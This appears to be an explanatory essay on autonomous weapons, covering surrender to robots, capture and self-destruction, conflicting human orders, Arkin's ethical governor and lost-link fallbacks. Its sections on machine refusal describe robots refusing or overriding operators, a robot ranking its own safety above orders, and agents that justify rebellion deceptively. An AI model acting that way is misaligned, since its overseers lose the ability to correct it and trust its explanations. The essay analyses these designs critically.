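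Time matters as well. A heavy torpedo may run for forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders on the way, Sparrow considers its sinking a tragedy but not a crime. He calls this a tight leash, because the person who fired could see the target and check it. A weapon on a long leash hunts for hours or months among targets that nobody has checked. The risk for each target is:

chance of attacking someone who has surrendered = chance that the target has surrendered × chance that the machine misses it

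If one ship in 1,000 surrenders during a torpedo's run, the torpedo's risk of attacking a ship that has surrendered is one in 1,000, because it cannot recognise surrender. If one in five of the people who meet the robot at the crossing surrenders, and the robot misses one surrender in 20, its risk is one in 100. The robot is therefore ten times as likely to attack someone who has surrendered, even though it is far better at recognising surrender.

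Even a low figure may not be enough. Nobody has looked at the particular man in the river, and Sparrow doubts that a favourable average calculated before launch counts as a reasonable precaution towards him. Sparrow says he remains conflicted, and the answer depends partly on whether the ban on denying quarter requires armies to keep surrender possible or only forbids them from deliberately ruling it out.

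Computer vision has improved greatly since he wrote, so seeing raised hands is less of a problem now, but better cameras help much less in judging whether a person really intends to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal war, also concedes the weapons' "very real limitations".

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

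Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian machines several times, and a person was in control in every account that identifies the controller. So while these cases are good evidence that people will surrender to a robot, they don't establish that software can recognize a surrender.

By 2022, Ukraine had a procedure for surrendering to aerial drones, as part of a programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline and raises both hands when a quadcopter arrives. The operator moves it up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian soldiers. In *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), two American military law teachers argue that the surrender takes effect once the soldier obeys the drone, even if it is unarmed, because its operator controls him much as a lone infantryman sent to fetch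 him would.

On a stricter view, nobody can surrender to an aircraft whose crew cannot take him into custody. American Apache pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that they could not surrender to an aircraft. The captor's duties also depend on when a soldier falls into the enemy's power, because he then becomes a prisoner of war, entitled to food, protection and medical care. A quadcopter can provide little of that. But Articles of War stresses that a force may not refuse a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient.

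The first well-known surrender to ground robots took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. A Ukrainian commander named Zinkevych describes it in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*. His unit attacked a fortified shelter with aerial drones and two explosive ground robots while its infantry stayed five kilometres away. The first robot blew up the entrance. As the second approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they would surrender. President Zelensky publicised the operation the following April, but Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) dates it to the previous summer. The *Wall Street Journal* covered a different robot assault. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that the newspaper reported no surrenders there, and that the Ukrainians who entered the position found bodies.

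In January 2026 a video showed three Russians walking with raised hands towards a Droid TW-7.62, a tracked robot with a machine gun. According to Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*, its software can identify targets by itself. *Momenti kur ushtarët rusë të frikësuar i dorëzohen robotit ukrainas*, an article on the Kosovan news site Telegrafi that relays a British report, describes the robot as remote-controlled and operated by Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Software may have helped to find the men, but the operator decided whether to shoot them.

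Oleg Fedorishin, research director at the robot's maker, DevDroid, mentioned other surrenders to the company's machines. He sees a clear advantage in using them, because a soldier who fakes surrender and sets off a grenade would destroy only a robot. Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre* reports that he also suspected Ukrainian soldiers were nearby in January, so the robot may have made the first contact without carrying out the rest of the capture.

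The largest claim comes from Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which reported in autumn 2026 that it had captured more than 250 Russians in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in the east. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes robots with heavy guns that the Ukrainians dropped from the air more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled from distant command centres. In the corps's video, human soldiers guard the prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the claims.

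It is hard to know how much the robots contributed to the surrenders. The prisoners blamed hunger, exhaustion, chaos and threats from their own commanders, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi*. The corps's chief of staff told NV, in *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), that the captured units had been encircled. Starving, encircled soldiers might have surrendered to human troops too. Ukraine also has good reason to publicize the surrenders that went well, so outsiders cannot estimate how often a machine killed someone trying to surrender.

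### When somebody takes the robot

The best-known seizures of American sea drones happened in peacetime and involved unarmed machines. The details below come mainly from American military statements.

| Seizure | What the machine did | What people did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An underwater glider off the Philippines, December 2016 | Surfaced for collection and did not resist | A Chinese navy crew took it by small boat, while the American survey ship *Bowditch* demanded it back by radio | China returned it five days later, after talks |
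| A sail-powered drone in the Gulf, August 2022 | Did not resist the tow | An Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship towed it, and the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter | The Iranians dropped the tow line after about four hours |
| Two sail-powered drones in the Red Sea, September 2022 | Did not resist | An Iranian warship's crew hauled them aboard, and two American destroyers responded | The Iranians released them the next day, with cameras missing |

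China and Iran both presented the drones as possible dangers to shipping. People settled each case by talking or by sending ships, and no self-protection rule in the machine played a part. The losses were small, because the glider cost about $150,000 and the Navy said the Iranian cases involved no sensitive data. The outcome might have differed for an armed robot with secret software, or in a war, when nobody would return a captured machine.

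A robot facing capture can flee, erase its data, disable itself or blow itself up. Fleeing does the least harm if the alarm is false, but an underwater glider moves at less than one knot, too slow to escape a rowing boat.

A robot that encrypts everything it stores can make its data unreadable almost instantly by destroying the key. The hardware is still left for enemy engineers to study, which was one worry after Iran took an American stealth drone in 2011. Erasing the data can also destroy evidence. Sparrow points out that a robot's recordings may be the only proof that someone feigned surrender, and they might equally show that the robot shot a man whose surrender was real. Engineers can reduce the loss by having the robot transmit a copy first, if there is a link.

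A robot can disable itself by locking its gun or burning out its firing circuits. This prevents the enemy from using the gun against the platoon, but a false alarm leaves the platoon without a guard. Self-destruction protects the most secrets and is the only one of the four options meant to cause an explosion next to whoever has come to take the robot.

The person who takes the robot is often not an enemy. In December 2020 an Indonesian fisherman found an underwater glider, apparently Chinese, near the Selayar islands. The firing threshold p > W/(W + S) also applies here, with p as the probability that the person is an enemy seizing the robot. If an innocent life is worth 50 (W) and the secrets and hardware together are worth 5 (S), the robot should explode only when p exceeds 0.91. If the robot has already erased its secrets and only hardware worth 1 remains, the explosion is harder to justify,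 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

### Booby-traps and people who approach

An explosive charge that goes off when someone touches the robot may legally be a booby-trap. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines a booby-trap as a device meant to kill or injure that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object, or does something apparently safe. A robot with a visible machine gun hardly looks harmless, but a burnt-out robot or a glider on a beach might.

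The protocol allows some booby-traps but forbids using them against civilians or indiscriminately, or attaching them to the wounded, the dead, medical equipment, toys or food. It also restricts them in towns where no ground fighting is under way or about to start. Tangermann reports that a Ukrainian medical battalion originally asked for the Droid robot to evacuate casualties under fire. A touch-sensitive charge on such a robot would be illegal anywhere while it was carrying a wounded soldier.

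The legal question depends on what triggers the charge. Setting it off remotely after watching enemy soldiers climb onto the robot is close to an ordinary attack, and the operator must check that they are soldiers and have not surrendered. The protocol also limits charges on timers or remote control, but only those placed by hand, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes a robot that drove itself into position. If the charge detonates when a person comes near, countries that have joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, would also have to consider whether the parked robot has become a mine. A siren and a spoken countdown would make the explosion less unexpected and give a fisherman time to run, but they would give enemy soldiers the same time.

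Such a charge is particularly dangerous to a surrendering soldier, because he may walk straight up to the robot. At Kharkiv the Russians surrendered to a machine that was itself a bomb. At the crossing, the man the operator wants alive might climb the bank with empty hands and stop an arm's length from the gun. If the robot treats anyone that close as trying to steal it, it will kill the prisoner it has just taken, so the filter that stops the gun from firing also has to stop the charge from detonating.

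## When a human order contradicts the list

At the crossing, the operator orders the robot to take the man alive, but shooting or retreating may rank higher on the robot's list. The order changes the robot's behaviour only if the software ranks it high enough.

### What "take him alive" changes

If live orders rank first, capture becomes the top objective and the robot advances under the invented scores for the crossing, regardless of the list the commander loaded at dusk. If the order enters at the bottom of a strict list headed by survival, it has no effect and the robot withdraws, even though the operator's screen might show "order accepted".

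With a weighted list, the effect of an order is harder to predict from the control station. If survival has a weight of 4 and the other two objectives have a weight of 1, the robot would fire. An order that raises the weight on capture makes the robot advance instead once that weight passes about 1.8. If an engineer has set the weight on survival at 30, the weight on capture must pass about 13 before the robot advances. The same order could therefore lead one robot to take a prisoner and have no effect on another of the same model.

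The order also forbids shooting and assigns a task, capturing the man. If the software only filters out "fire", a robot that puts survival first will still withdraw, and the man will be alive but uncaptured across the river. The software also has to move capture up the list for the robot to take him prisoner.

Live orders should not outrank everything, or an order to shoot a prisoner would override the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. They can rank below the legal constraints and above the mission's other preferences. Even then, a robot ordered to take a man alive would hold its fire if he got past it and ran at the platoon with a grenade. The operator could add "unless he threatens the platoon", but only if somebody has already defined such a threat for the software.

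### Four kinds of conflict

When a person orders a robot to stop before its mission is finished, American policy and the main published designs favour the stop order. Under the American definition, an operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) proposes letting one person at the console block the robot's fire immediately, without first reading an explanation. Unlike a shot, a mistaken halt can usually be reversed, because a commander can restart the mission.

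When an order to attack conflicts with a prohibition, whether the robot should obey depends on who can lift that prohibition. Weapons hold allows a soldier to fire when ordered to, so an order to shoot is consistent with it. A commander who drew a no-fire area on the map can also remove it. But no one can authorise fire on a wounded man who is out of the fight. Arkin and colleagues describe video footage in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is then ordered to kill the wounded man. Both a pilot and a robot should refuse that order. The software therefore has to store the name or rank of whoever may lift each prohibition, and mark the prohibitions that nobody may lift.

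If a commander orders the robot to accept its own destruction, the order should override the list. Armies send soldiers into serious danger, and a machine has no right to life that would count against such an order. The robot should still check that the operator understands the danger. For example, if the ground ahead has collapsed and an operator watching delayed video types "forward", the robot should report the drop and wait, then go if the operator confirms.

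Two people may also give the robot contradictory orders. The platoon leader wants the man alive, but the company commander, on another channel, orders the robot to shoot. Under the chain of command, the senior officer's order takes precedence, even if she has the worse view of the river. A human sentry would tell her about the first order and let the two officers resolve the conflict. A robot can do the same if its designers program it to hold fire until they do, as long as nobody is in immediate danger.

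Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, show how to program different levels of authority. In their system, the robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants unless the goal is reserved for an administrator. An army could let anyone with access to the controls stop the robot, but let only its commander restart or sacrifice it. The paper's published rules don't include a way to choose between two supervisors who want opposite things.

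### How a robot handles a live order

The operator's message has to pass through several steps before it changes anything at the river, and it can fail at each of them.

| Step | What happens at the crossing | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | The robot checks the code on the message | The enemy has captured a control set, or the operator has last week's codes |
| Check authority | It looks up whether this person may change the mission | A new officer has taken over and nobody has updated the file |
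| Compare with fixed limits | It tests the order against the prohibitions | The camera misses raised hands, or a rule blocks a lawful act |
| Execute or refuse | It changes the ranking and picks an action | It has no behaviour for taking prisoners, or it has already fired |
| Report | It tells the operator what it has done | The reply gets lost, or "accepted" means only "received" |
| Record | It stores the order, the times and the sensor data | The robot is destroyed, or erases its memory to avoid capture |

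A valid code shows which control set sent a message, but not who was using it. Stricter checks block more enemy messages but also more genuine ones, such as those from an operator whose codes are out of date. In 2003 a Patriot crew lacked the codes for a simple challenge that might have identified a friendly jet. Designers can set a different standard for each kind of order. Orders to fire should get stricter checks because a forged one could kill someone within seconds.

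The operator will plan around what the robot reports. An operator who believes the robot has accepted an order to take a prisoner may send two soldiers down to the bank to collect him. The robot therefore needs separate replies for receiving an order, accepting it and completing it.

An order can also pass every check but arrive too late. Suppose the video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes two seconds to see the problem and press a stop key, and the signal takes another half-second to get back. With a tenth of a second for the checks, the robot stops 3.1 seconds after the event that alarmed the operator. If it fires two seconds after that event, the stop order comes too late to prevent the shot, and a typed order would take even longer. When only the robot is in danger, the designers could make it announce the shot and wait four seconds, which would give the operator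 time to stop it.

How late an order can still take effect depends on the weapon. The Golden Horde bombs accepted a new target in flight, but no order can stop a bullet after it is fired. A robot that receives a stop order after firing should report that the order came too late, and record when it fired and when the order arrived. Otherwise an investigator might mistake a radio delay for disobedience, or disobedience for a radio delay.

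An order to fire may also be out of date when it arrives, because the targeted person may have surrendered in the meantime. It should therefore expire after a few seconds, while an order to stop should stay in force until someone with authority lifts it.

The records are useful only if somebody sorts them. Slavkovik and her co-authors (2026) distinguish four types of disobedience by software agents: direct violation, justified exception, civil disobedience and trolling. Their system waives penalties for justified exceptions. It penalises civil disobedience but also logs it as a sign that a rule may need reform. An army could borrow part of this system to decide how to respond to refusals. If a robot refused an order because its camera misidentified a branch as a raised arm, engineers should fix the camera. Repeated refusals under the same rule might mean that lawyers should rewrite it.

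### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for the comparison with fixed limits is the ethical governor, which Arkin and his team at Georgia Tech built as a prototype around 2009. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Before any shot, it applies a test:

permission to fire = the target is identified with enough confidence AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies

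Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations to use force come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. Arkin and colleagues require an obligation before a robot can fire because they don't think it should kill merely because the law permits it. If a target is an enemy soldier but the mission's orders authorise force only against vehicles, the robot's ethical governor blocks the shot. If it allows a shot, it searches for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians and property.

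The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose other software attacked every enemy it identified. One scenario came from a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The drone recognised the fighters, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
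|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The weapon stays locked |
| Do not fire | Yes, with two people | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | None | The robot fires |
| Fire | Yes, with one person | The weapon is locked |

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the override that blocks a shot is "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". Releasing the weapon against the governor's decision is deliberately harder. The operator must first read and tick off each prohibition that the shot would break. Then two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must send separate coded messages in the right order. The system then notifies military lawyers. It also notifies international authorities, though few armies seem likely to agree to that.

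Arkin and colleagues justify the override with the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a leader might break the laws of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe" but would have to bear the guilt. They generally advise against using it, and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out so that the system can err only by not firing. Leaving it out seems the better choice for a robot under a platoon's control, since a platoon leader is unlikely to face a catastrophe on that scale. Two keys also protect better against one reckless operator than against a shared mistake like the one Ramos and his men made in Afghanistan.

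The table also creates a risk that programmers could miss, because the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the operator presses it to stop a shot at the man in the river, and the man then raises his hands. The governor now forbids the shot as well, and the override, still on, turns that into permission to fire. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software applied it again each time the governor's decision changed. A simpler remedy is a separate stop command that always means "do not fire".

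The governor works with a responsibility advisor, which records who accepted which responsibilities before the mission. The advisor checks the operator's identity and training date, presents each obligation with a related news story, and shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility. An override makes the robot an extension of the person using it, who must accept all responsibility for what follows. However, a typed name would not settle who was legally responsible.

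A researcher tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This is evidence that the program worked, but it doesn't show that a tired operator would read the messages. People routinely accept software licences without reading them, so ticked boxes are weak evidence that anyone understood the mission.

The design dates from a period when researchers expected to write a robot's ethics as explicit logical rules. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend machine learning for the ethical components, and they ruled out any learned change to the rules during a mission, so an inspector could read every rule. The governor also depended on accurate target identification, which the team assumed would become possible. Modern robots mostly identify objects with trained neural networks, so an inspector could read the rule against shooting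 a man who surrenders but could not read how the network classifies his hands as raised or not.

### A fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already in use on American fighters, overrules the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, lists the system's requirements in order of priority: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and last prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose.

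"Do no harm" means the recovery must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, make the aircraft uncontrollable, or endanger either one. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this as a separate requirement from avoiding unnecessary activations. "Do not interfere" lets pilots fly low, drop weapons and dogfight without the software pulling them away.

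If a computer applied that order as strict priority, it would never take control, because every takeover interferes with the pilot. The second requirement avoids this by making an exception for activations needed to prevent a collision. The ranking mainly affects when the software takes over. The software predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the last moment, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control.

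By the end of the delay, a conscious pilot who knew about the danger would already have pulled up. Failure to do so is therefore good evidence that the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or lost track of the ground. Silence from the operator at the crossing is much harder to interpret, because the operator might approve, be asleep or have a broken radio.

Engineers first gave pilots a complete override, because pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. A hazard entry by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the test engineer Mark Skoog on why his team changed this in an early test programme. In some recoveries, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude because the pilot overrode the system for only 0.3 seconds. The team stopped the pilot from controlling roll and yaw during the manoeuvre, but let him pull up harder. He could still turn the whole system off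 with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. The quotation is second-hand, and the details may differ between aircraft. However, Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its undated page *Auto GCAS* confirms that pilots can override it.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the software, and officials sometimes disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s. Everyone counted the one in June 2020, when the software recovered a jet that was upside down and diving at about 600 mph. The Air Force Safety Center also counted the other two, but Lockheed did not. In one of those, in 2016, the software only sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered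 the aircraft. F-22 saves are also harder to judge because that version of the software relies on a minimum altitude the pilot sets and doesn't adjust to the terrain below. These disputes leave the exact total uncertain but don't cast doubt on the F-16 record.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, collisions with the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. By the autumn of 2010, its tests of Auto GCAS had produced 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on whether it avoided nuisance activations, whether its manoeuvres resembled what a pilot would choose, and on training. The Air Force fielded the system on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of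 jet.

Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a machine can safely take control from a person in a narrow emergency, but it gives much less support for letting a machine judge whether an order is lawful. Mountains are on the map, and a pilot diving toward one almost always wants to avoid it. A robot has no comparable map of who has surrendered, and an officer who orders it to shoot will usually still want it to shoot after it objects.

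### Whether a machine should refuse an order

Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a lethal robot should have the same right or even duty. They quote a US Air Force pamphlet under which members of the armed forces "are bound to obey only lawful orders". Acting under orders can excuse a soldier, unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

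A robot does not have ordinary sense. Arkin and colleagues reply that if a robot cannot understand what is wrong with an order, responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. That may help a court assign blame, but it doesn't help the robot recognise that the order is wrong. Engineers can address the most obvious cases, such as an order to shoot a wounded man lying in front of the camera.

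A robot's veto would also preserve a check on officers. An officer who wants prisoners killed has to find soldiers willing to kill them, and some will refuse or report him. If robots obey every order from a valid control set, he no longer needs anyone's consent. If a robot has a veto, he can't threaten it or appeal to its loyalty, although he might pressure the technician who can disable the veto.

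Briggs and Scheutz built a general method for rejecting commands. Their robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to obey by the speaker's role, and would break a norm by doing it. In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk off the edge of a raised surface. It refused twice and explained that there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the promise as an exception and walked. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses Asimov's second and third laws, since the robot put its own safety above an order.

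That design would need large changes before anyone could use it in combat. It treats any task that might harm anyone as unsafe, so an armed robot would object to every order to fire. It also has no way to check the promise. An officer could overcome the same kind of objection by typing "he's faking". Still, asking for a reason would make the officer pause and leave a record of the claim.

*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) considers non-compliance more broadly, including how an agent might explain itself to others. In an earlier paper, written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Aha and Coman argued that protest and refusal by machines can support ethics and safety. The 2018 paper includes what they call counternarrative intelligence, the ability to produce alternative accounts that justify a rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". A weapon should not be able to do this deceptively,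 because investigators could not then trust the reasons it gave for refusing.

The most practical objection to a veto is that the machine will often be wrong when it refuses an order. Suppose officers give 1,000 orders to fire, of which 10 are unlawful. A veto that blocks nine of those 10, and also blocks 5% of the lawful orders by mistake, produces about 59 refusals, about 50 of them mistaken. It may still be worth having if an unlawful killing is more than about five and a half times as bad as a blocked lawful shot. But operators who see that most refusals are mistakes will stop reading the machine's reasons and demand a way to bypass the veto.

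A narrower veto would do better in that respect. If it covered only the clearest cases, it might block six of the 10 unlawful orders and just five lawful ones, so more than half of its refusals would be right. But it would let through four unlawful orders instead of one.

Enemies can also exploit a veto. If they learn that the robot never fires near a cemetery, they can set up their mortars in one, and the robot would refuse an order to fire on them even though the law may allow an attack on a protected site that the enemy is fighting from. Ramos argues against letting software decide to kill, using the example of a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The same uncertainty affects software that decides whether to refuse an order.

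Commanders lose some control as well. A platoon that relies on a robot to cover the river needs to know beforehand when the robot will not fire. Officers can plan around a short, fixed list of refusals much more easily than around a machine that judges each order afresh. A system that learned its behaviour in training may instead defer too readily to whoever is giving the orders.

### Refusing to fire but never refusing to stop

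One compromise is to let a robot refuse an order to fire but require it to obey any order to stop. The governor would work this way if it didn't have the override that releases the weapon. Auto GCAS already obeys orders to stop, since the pilot can always switch it off, even in a dive.

An enemy could exploit the rule by forging a stop and then attacking. Let q be the probability that a stop message is genuine, G the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and F the harm from obeying a forgery. The robot should obey when:

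q > F/(F + G)

If a genuine stop would save an innocent person worth 50 points, and obeying a forgery on a quiet night would cause an expected loss of 5, the robot should obey any message with more than about a 9% chance of being genuine. If soldiers worth 100 points would die without the robot's fire, the threshold rises to 67%. Rejecting a forgery does not break the compromise, but an operator with the wrong code could not tell a failed check from a refusal. A reasonable design would have the robot hold fire for a few seconds after any plausible stop message while it asks for better proof. Even a few seconds could be dangerous during an assault, and an enemy could keep sending forgeries, so the designers would have to limit how often an unproven message can pause the gun.

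Designers also have to define "stop". It could mean ceasing fire, standing still or switching off, and these are not equally safe. A robot carrying a wounded soldier through the river should not halt in midstream, and a drone that shuts down in the air could fall on someone. The rule works best if it covers only the weapon, so that the robot stops firing but may keep moving to a safe place.

Obeying a stop order can get people killed. If an operator switches off a vehicle's active protection just before a rocket arrives, the crew may die. But if the software could reject the order whenever it calculated that people were in danger, no one could cancel a false alarm like the one that led to the loss of the Tornado. People should generally be able to stop the system, even if they may be wrong to do so, because otherwise they couldn't correct its mistakes.

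The harder case is an order to stop that is part of a crime. Suppose the robot is protecting prisoners from an armed mob, and an officer orders it to stop so that the mob can kill them. A human guard ought to disobey. Under the compromise, the robot holds its fire, but it can sound an alarm, stay between the mob and the prisoners, and report the order to a higher headquarters. An exception would let it keep shooting against orders whenever its software judged that the officer was committing a crime, and research on command rejection has not shown that software can make that judgement reliably.

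Refusing to fire does less harm when people nearby can act for themselves. If the robot at the crossing wrongly refuses an order to shoot, the operator can wake the platoon, and the soldiers can use their own rifles. A robot guarding a position many kilometres from any soldier has no such backup, so a mistaken refusal could mean losing the position.

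## What the robot does when no order can reach it

An operator can correct a robot that wrongly refuses an order only while the radio link works. Hills, flat batteries and enemy jammers can all cut the link. The robot then follows its lost-link behaviour, which engineers or commanders have set in advance. Nobody can amend that part of the priority list until the link returns.

The robot first has to detect that it has lost the link. In a common design, the control station sends a short signal at regular intervals and the robot counts the ones it misses. Suppose the station sends a signal every second and one in ten is lost at random. A robot that reacts to three misses in a row will raise about 32 false alarms in a ten-hour night, while one that waits for five will raise about one every three nights. Real losses come in bursts, for example while the robot is behind a bank, so engineers have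 to allow a longer wait than random losses alone would require. During the wait, the robot acts on orders that may be out of date.

### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The chance to receive a recall or resume the mission | Time, and safety if the enemy is near |
| Return | The machine and any data it carries | The mission, even if the commander still wants it |
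| Land, or stop and shut down | People whom a drone might hit if it flew on without control | The machine, if the enemy holds the ground |
| Continue | The mission | The possibility of recall |
| Destroy itself | Secrets, and the weapon from reuse | The machine, the mission and perhaps anyone nearby |

The "return" setting puts the robot's survival above its mission. If the enemy switches on a jammer at the crossing, a robot with this setting drives back to the wood and leaves the ford open. It may also lead the enemy to the platoon, whose position the commander most wanted to hide. Even if she ranked "stop the man" first, an enemy with a jammer can make the robot act as though its own survival came first. A robot sent to collect pictures is an exception because it has to come back to complete its mission.

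The "continue" setting ranks the mission above the possibility of recall. A robot on guard stays at the river under its last orders, and an order to take the man alive would not reach it if sent after the jamming began. This may still be the best setting while the platoon sleeps, provided the robot's last orders were cautious.

A ground robot that loses its link can postpone the choice by waiting for hours, but an aircraft runs out of fuel, so planners may combine fallbacks, for example by having a drone circle for five minutes and then return. They may also change the fallback during the mission, from "return" on the way out to "continue" once the robot is guarding soldiers. Self-destruction makes most sense when the enemy is about to seize the robot, and a lost link alone is weak evidence of that.

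### The RQ-170 and the danger of a predictable fallback

An enemy who knows the fallback can cut the link to trigger it. Iran claims to have captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, this way. In December 2011, Iranian television showed the aircraft almost intact. The United States acknowledged losing a drone and asked for it back, but Iran refused.

An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that month that his country's specialists had first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then sent it false satellite navigation signals, a technique called spoofing, so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, Iran did not need to break into the drone's control system.

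American officials blamed a malfunction instead. Sceptics pointed out that military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to fake, and that an aircraft can check its position with inertial sensors, which measure its own movement. The drone might have lost its link through a fault, glided down and landed fairly gently by luck. Iran had kept the aircraft's underside hidden when showing it on television. The engineer attributed the damage there to the real base and the landing site differing in altitude by a few metres, but a rough landing after a malfunction would explain it equally well.

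In June 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone. False signals made the hovering aircraft appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over. The test makes the Iranian account more plausible but does not confirm it, because the test drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the question.

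Designers can learn from the Iranian account even if it is false. A robot that returns home should check its satellite position against its inertial sensors and landmarks, and stop relying on the satellites if the positions disagree. It then needs another fallback for when it doesn't know where it is. Varying the route home would also help, since an enemy can ambush a robot that always comes back the same way.

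### An attack that the commander cancels too late

In this fictional case, the company commander sends an armed robot to a farm six kilometres away. It travels at 12 kilometres an hour, and its lost-link setting is "continue".

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The commander orders the robot to destroy a rocket launcher at the farm |
| 02:10 | The link fails |
| 02:15 | A patrol reports that a family is sheltering beside the launcher, and the commander cancels the attack |
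| 02:30 | The robot reaches the farm |

The robot attacks at 02:30 unless its own sensors find the family, who may be in a cellar. The order may have been lawful at 02:00, and the commander cancelled it, as the law requires, when she learned that the expected harm to civilians had become excessive. If the fallback had been "wait", the robot would have stopped two kilometres into its journey, and the cancellation would have reached it whenever the link returned.

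Planners who want the robot to continue its mission without contact can still limit it in advance. They can set an expiry time for the order, draw a boundary around the target, or require a renewal signal, which is a message the commander must keep sending to maintain the robot's permission to attack.

| Limit | Result at the farm | What radio jamming does |
|---|---|---|
| The order expires at 02:40 | The robot attacks at 02:30 | It cannot extend the deadline, because the clock is on board |
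| The robot may attack only within 300 metres of the farm | The robot attacks at 02:30 | It has no direct effect, but jamming satellite navigation makes the boundary uncertain |
| Each renewal lasts ten minutes | Permission lapses by 02:20 and the robot never attacks | It ends any attack after ten minutes, whether or not the commander has cancelled |

The expiry time would have helped only if the robot had been late, for example because a ditch held it up until 03:00. An expiry time of 02:25 would have saved the family but also stopped every attack that ran on schedule. The enemy can also delay the robot past the expiry time by blocking the road.

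If the launcher had driven to a village, the boundary would have kept the robot from following it there. But the boundary works only if the robot knows its position. If jamming blocks satellite signals and the robot's own estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, the error after six kilometres is 120 metres, so planners would have to cut the 300-metre limit to 180 metres to be sure the robot stayed within 300. Spoofing is worse, because false signals could make the robot place a distant village inside the boundary.

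Only the renewal signal stops this attack, because the commander can cancel by no longer sending it. If each renewal lasts L minutes, the robot can attack for up to L minutes after she stops sending, and the mission can survive about L minutes of jamming. A larger L therefore lets the mission survive longer jamming, but it also lengthens the period in which the robot may carry out a cancelled attack. Each renewal also needs a new code, or the enemy could record an old renewal and replay it.

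The right length depends on how likely a cancellation is. Let c be the probability that the commander has cancelled since the link failed, V the value of an attack she still wants, and H the harm of one she has cancelled. Continuing is better than giving up when:

(1 − c)V > cH, or c < V/(V + H)

With V at 10 and H at 50, the robot should give up once c reaches one in six. If commanders cancel 1% of the remaining attacks each minute, c reaches that level after about 18 minutes. The robot in the example would have given up at 02:28, two minutes before reaching the farm. These figures are invented, and using a single rate is a large simplification, since cancellations should be much more common near houses than in open desert.

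### The American rule on lost communications

In 2012, the first version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that event, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a tank that the operator had marked, but it could not choose another to attack.

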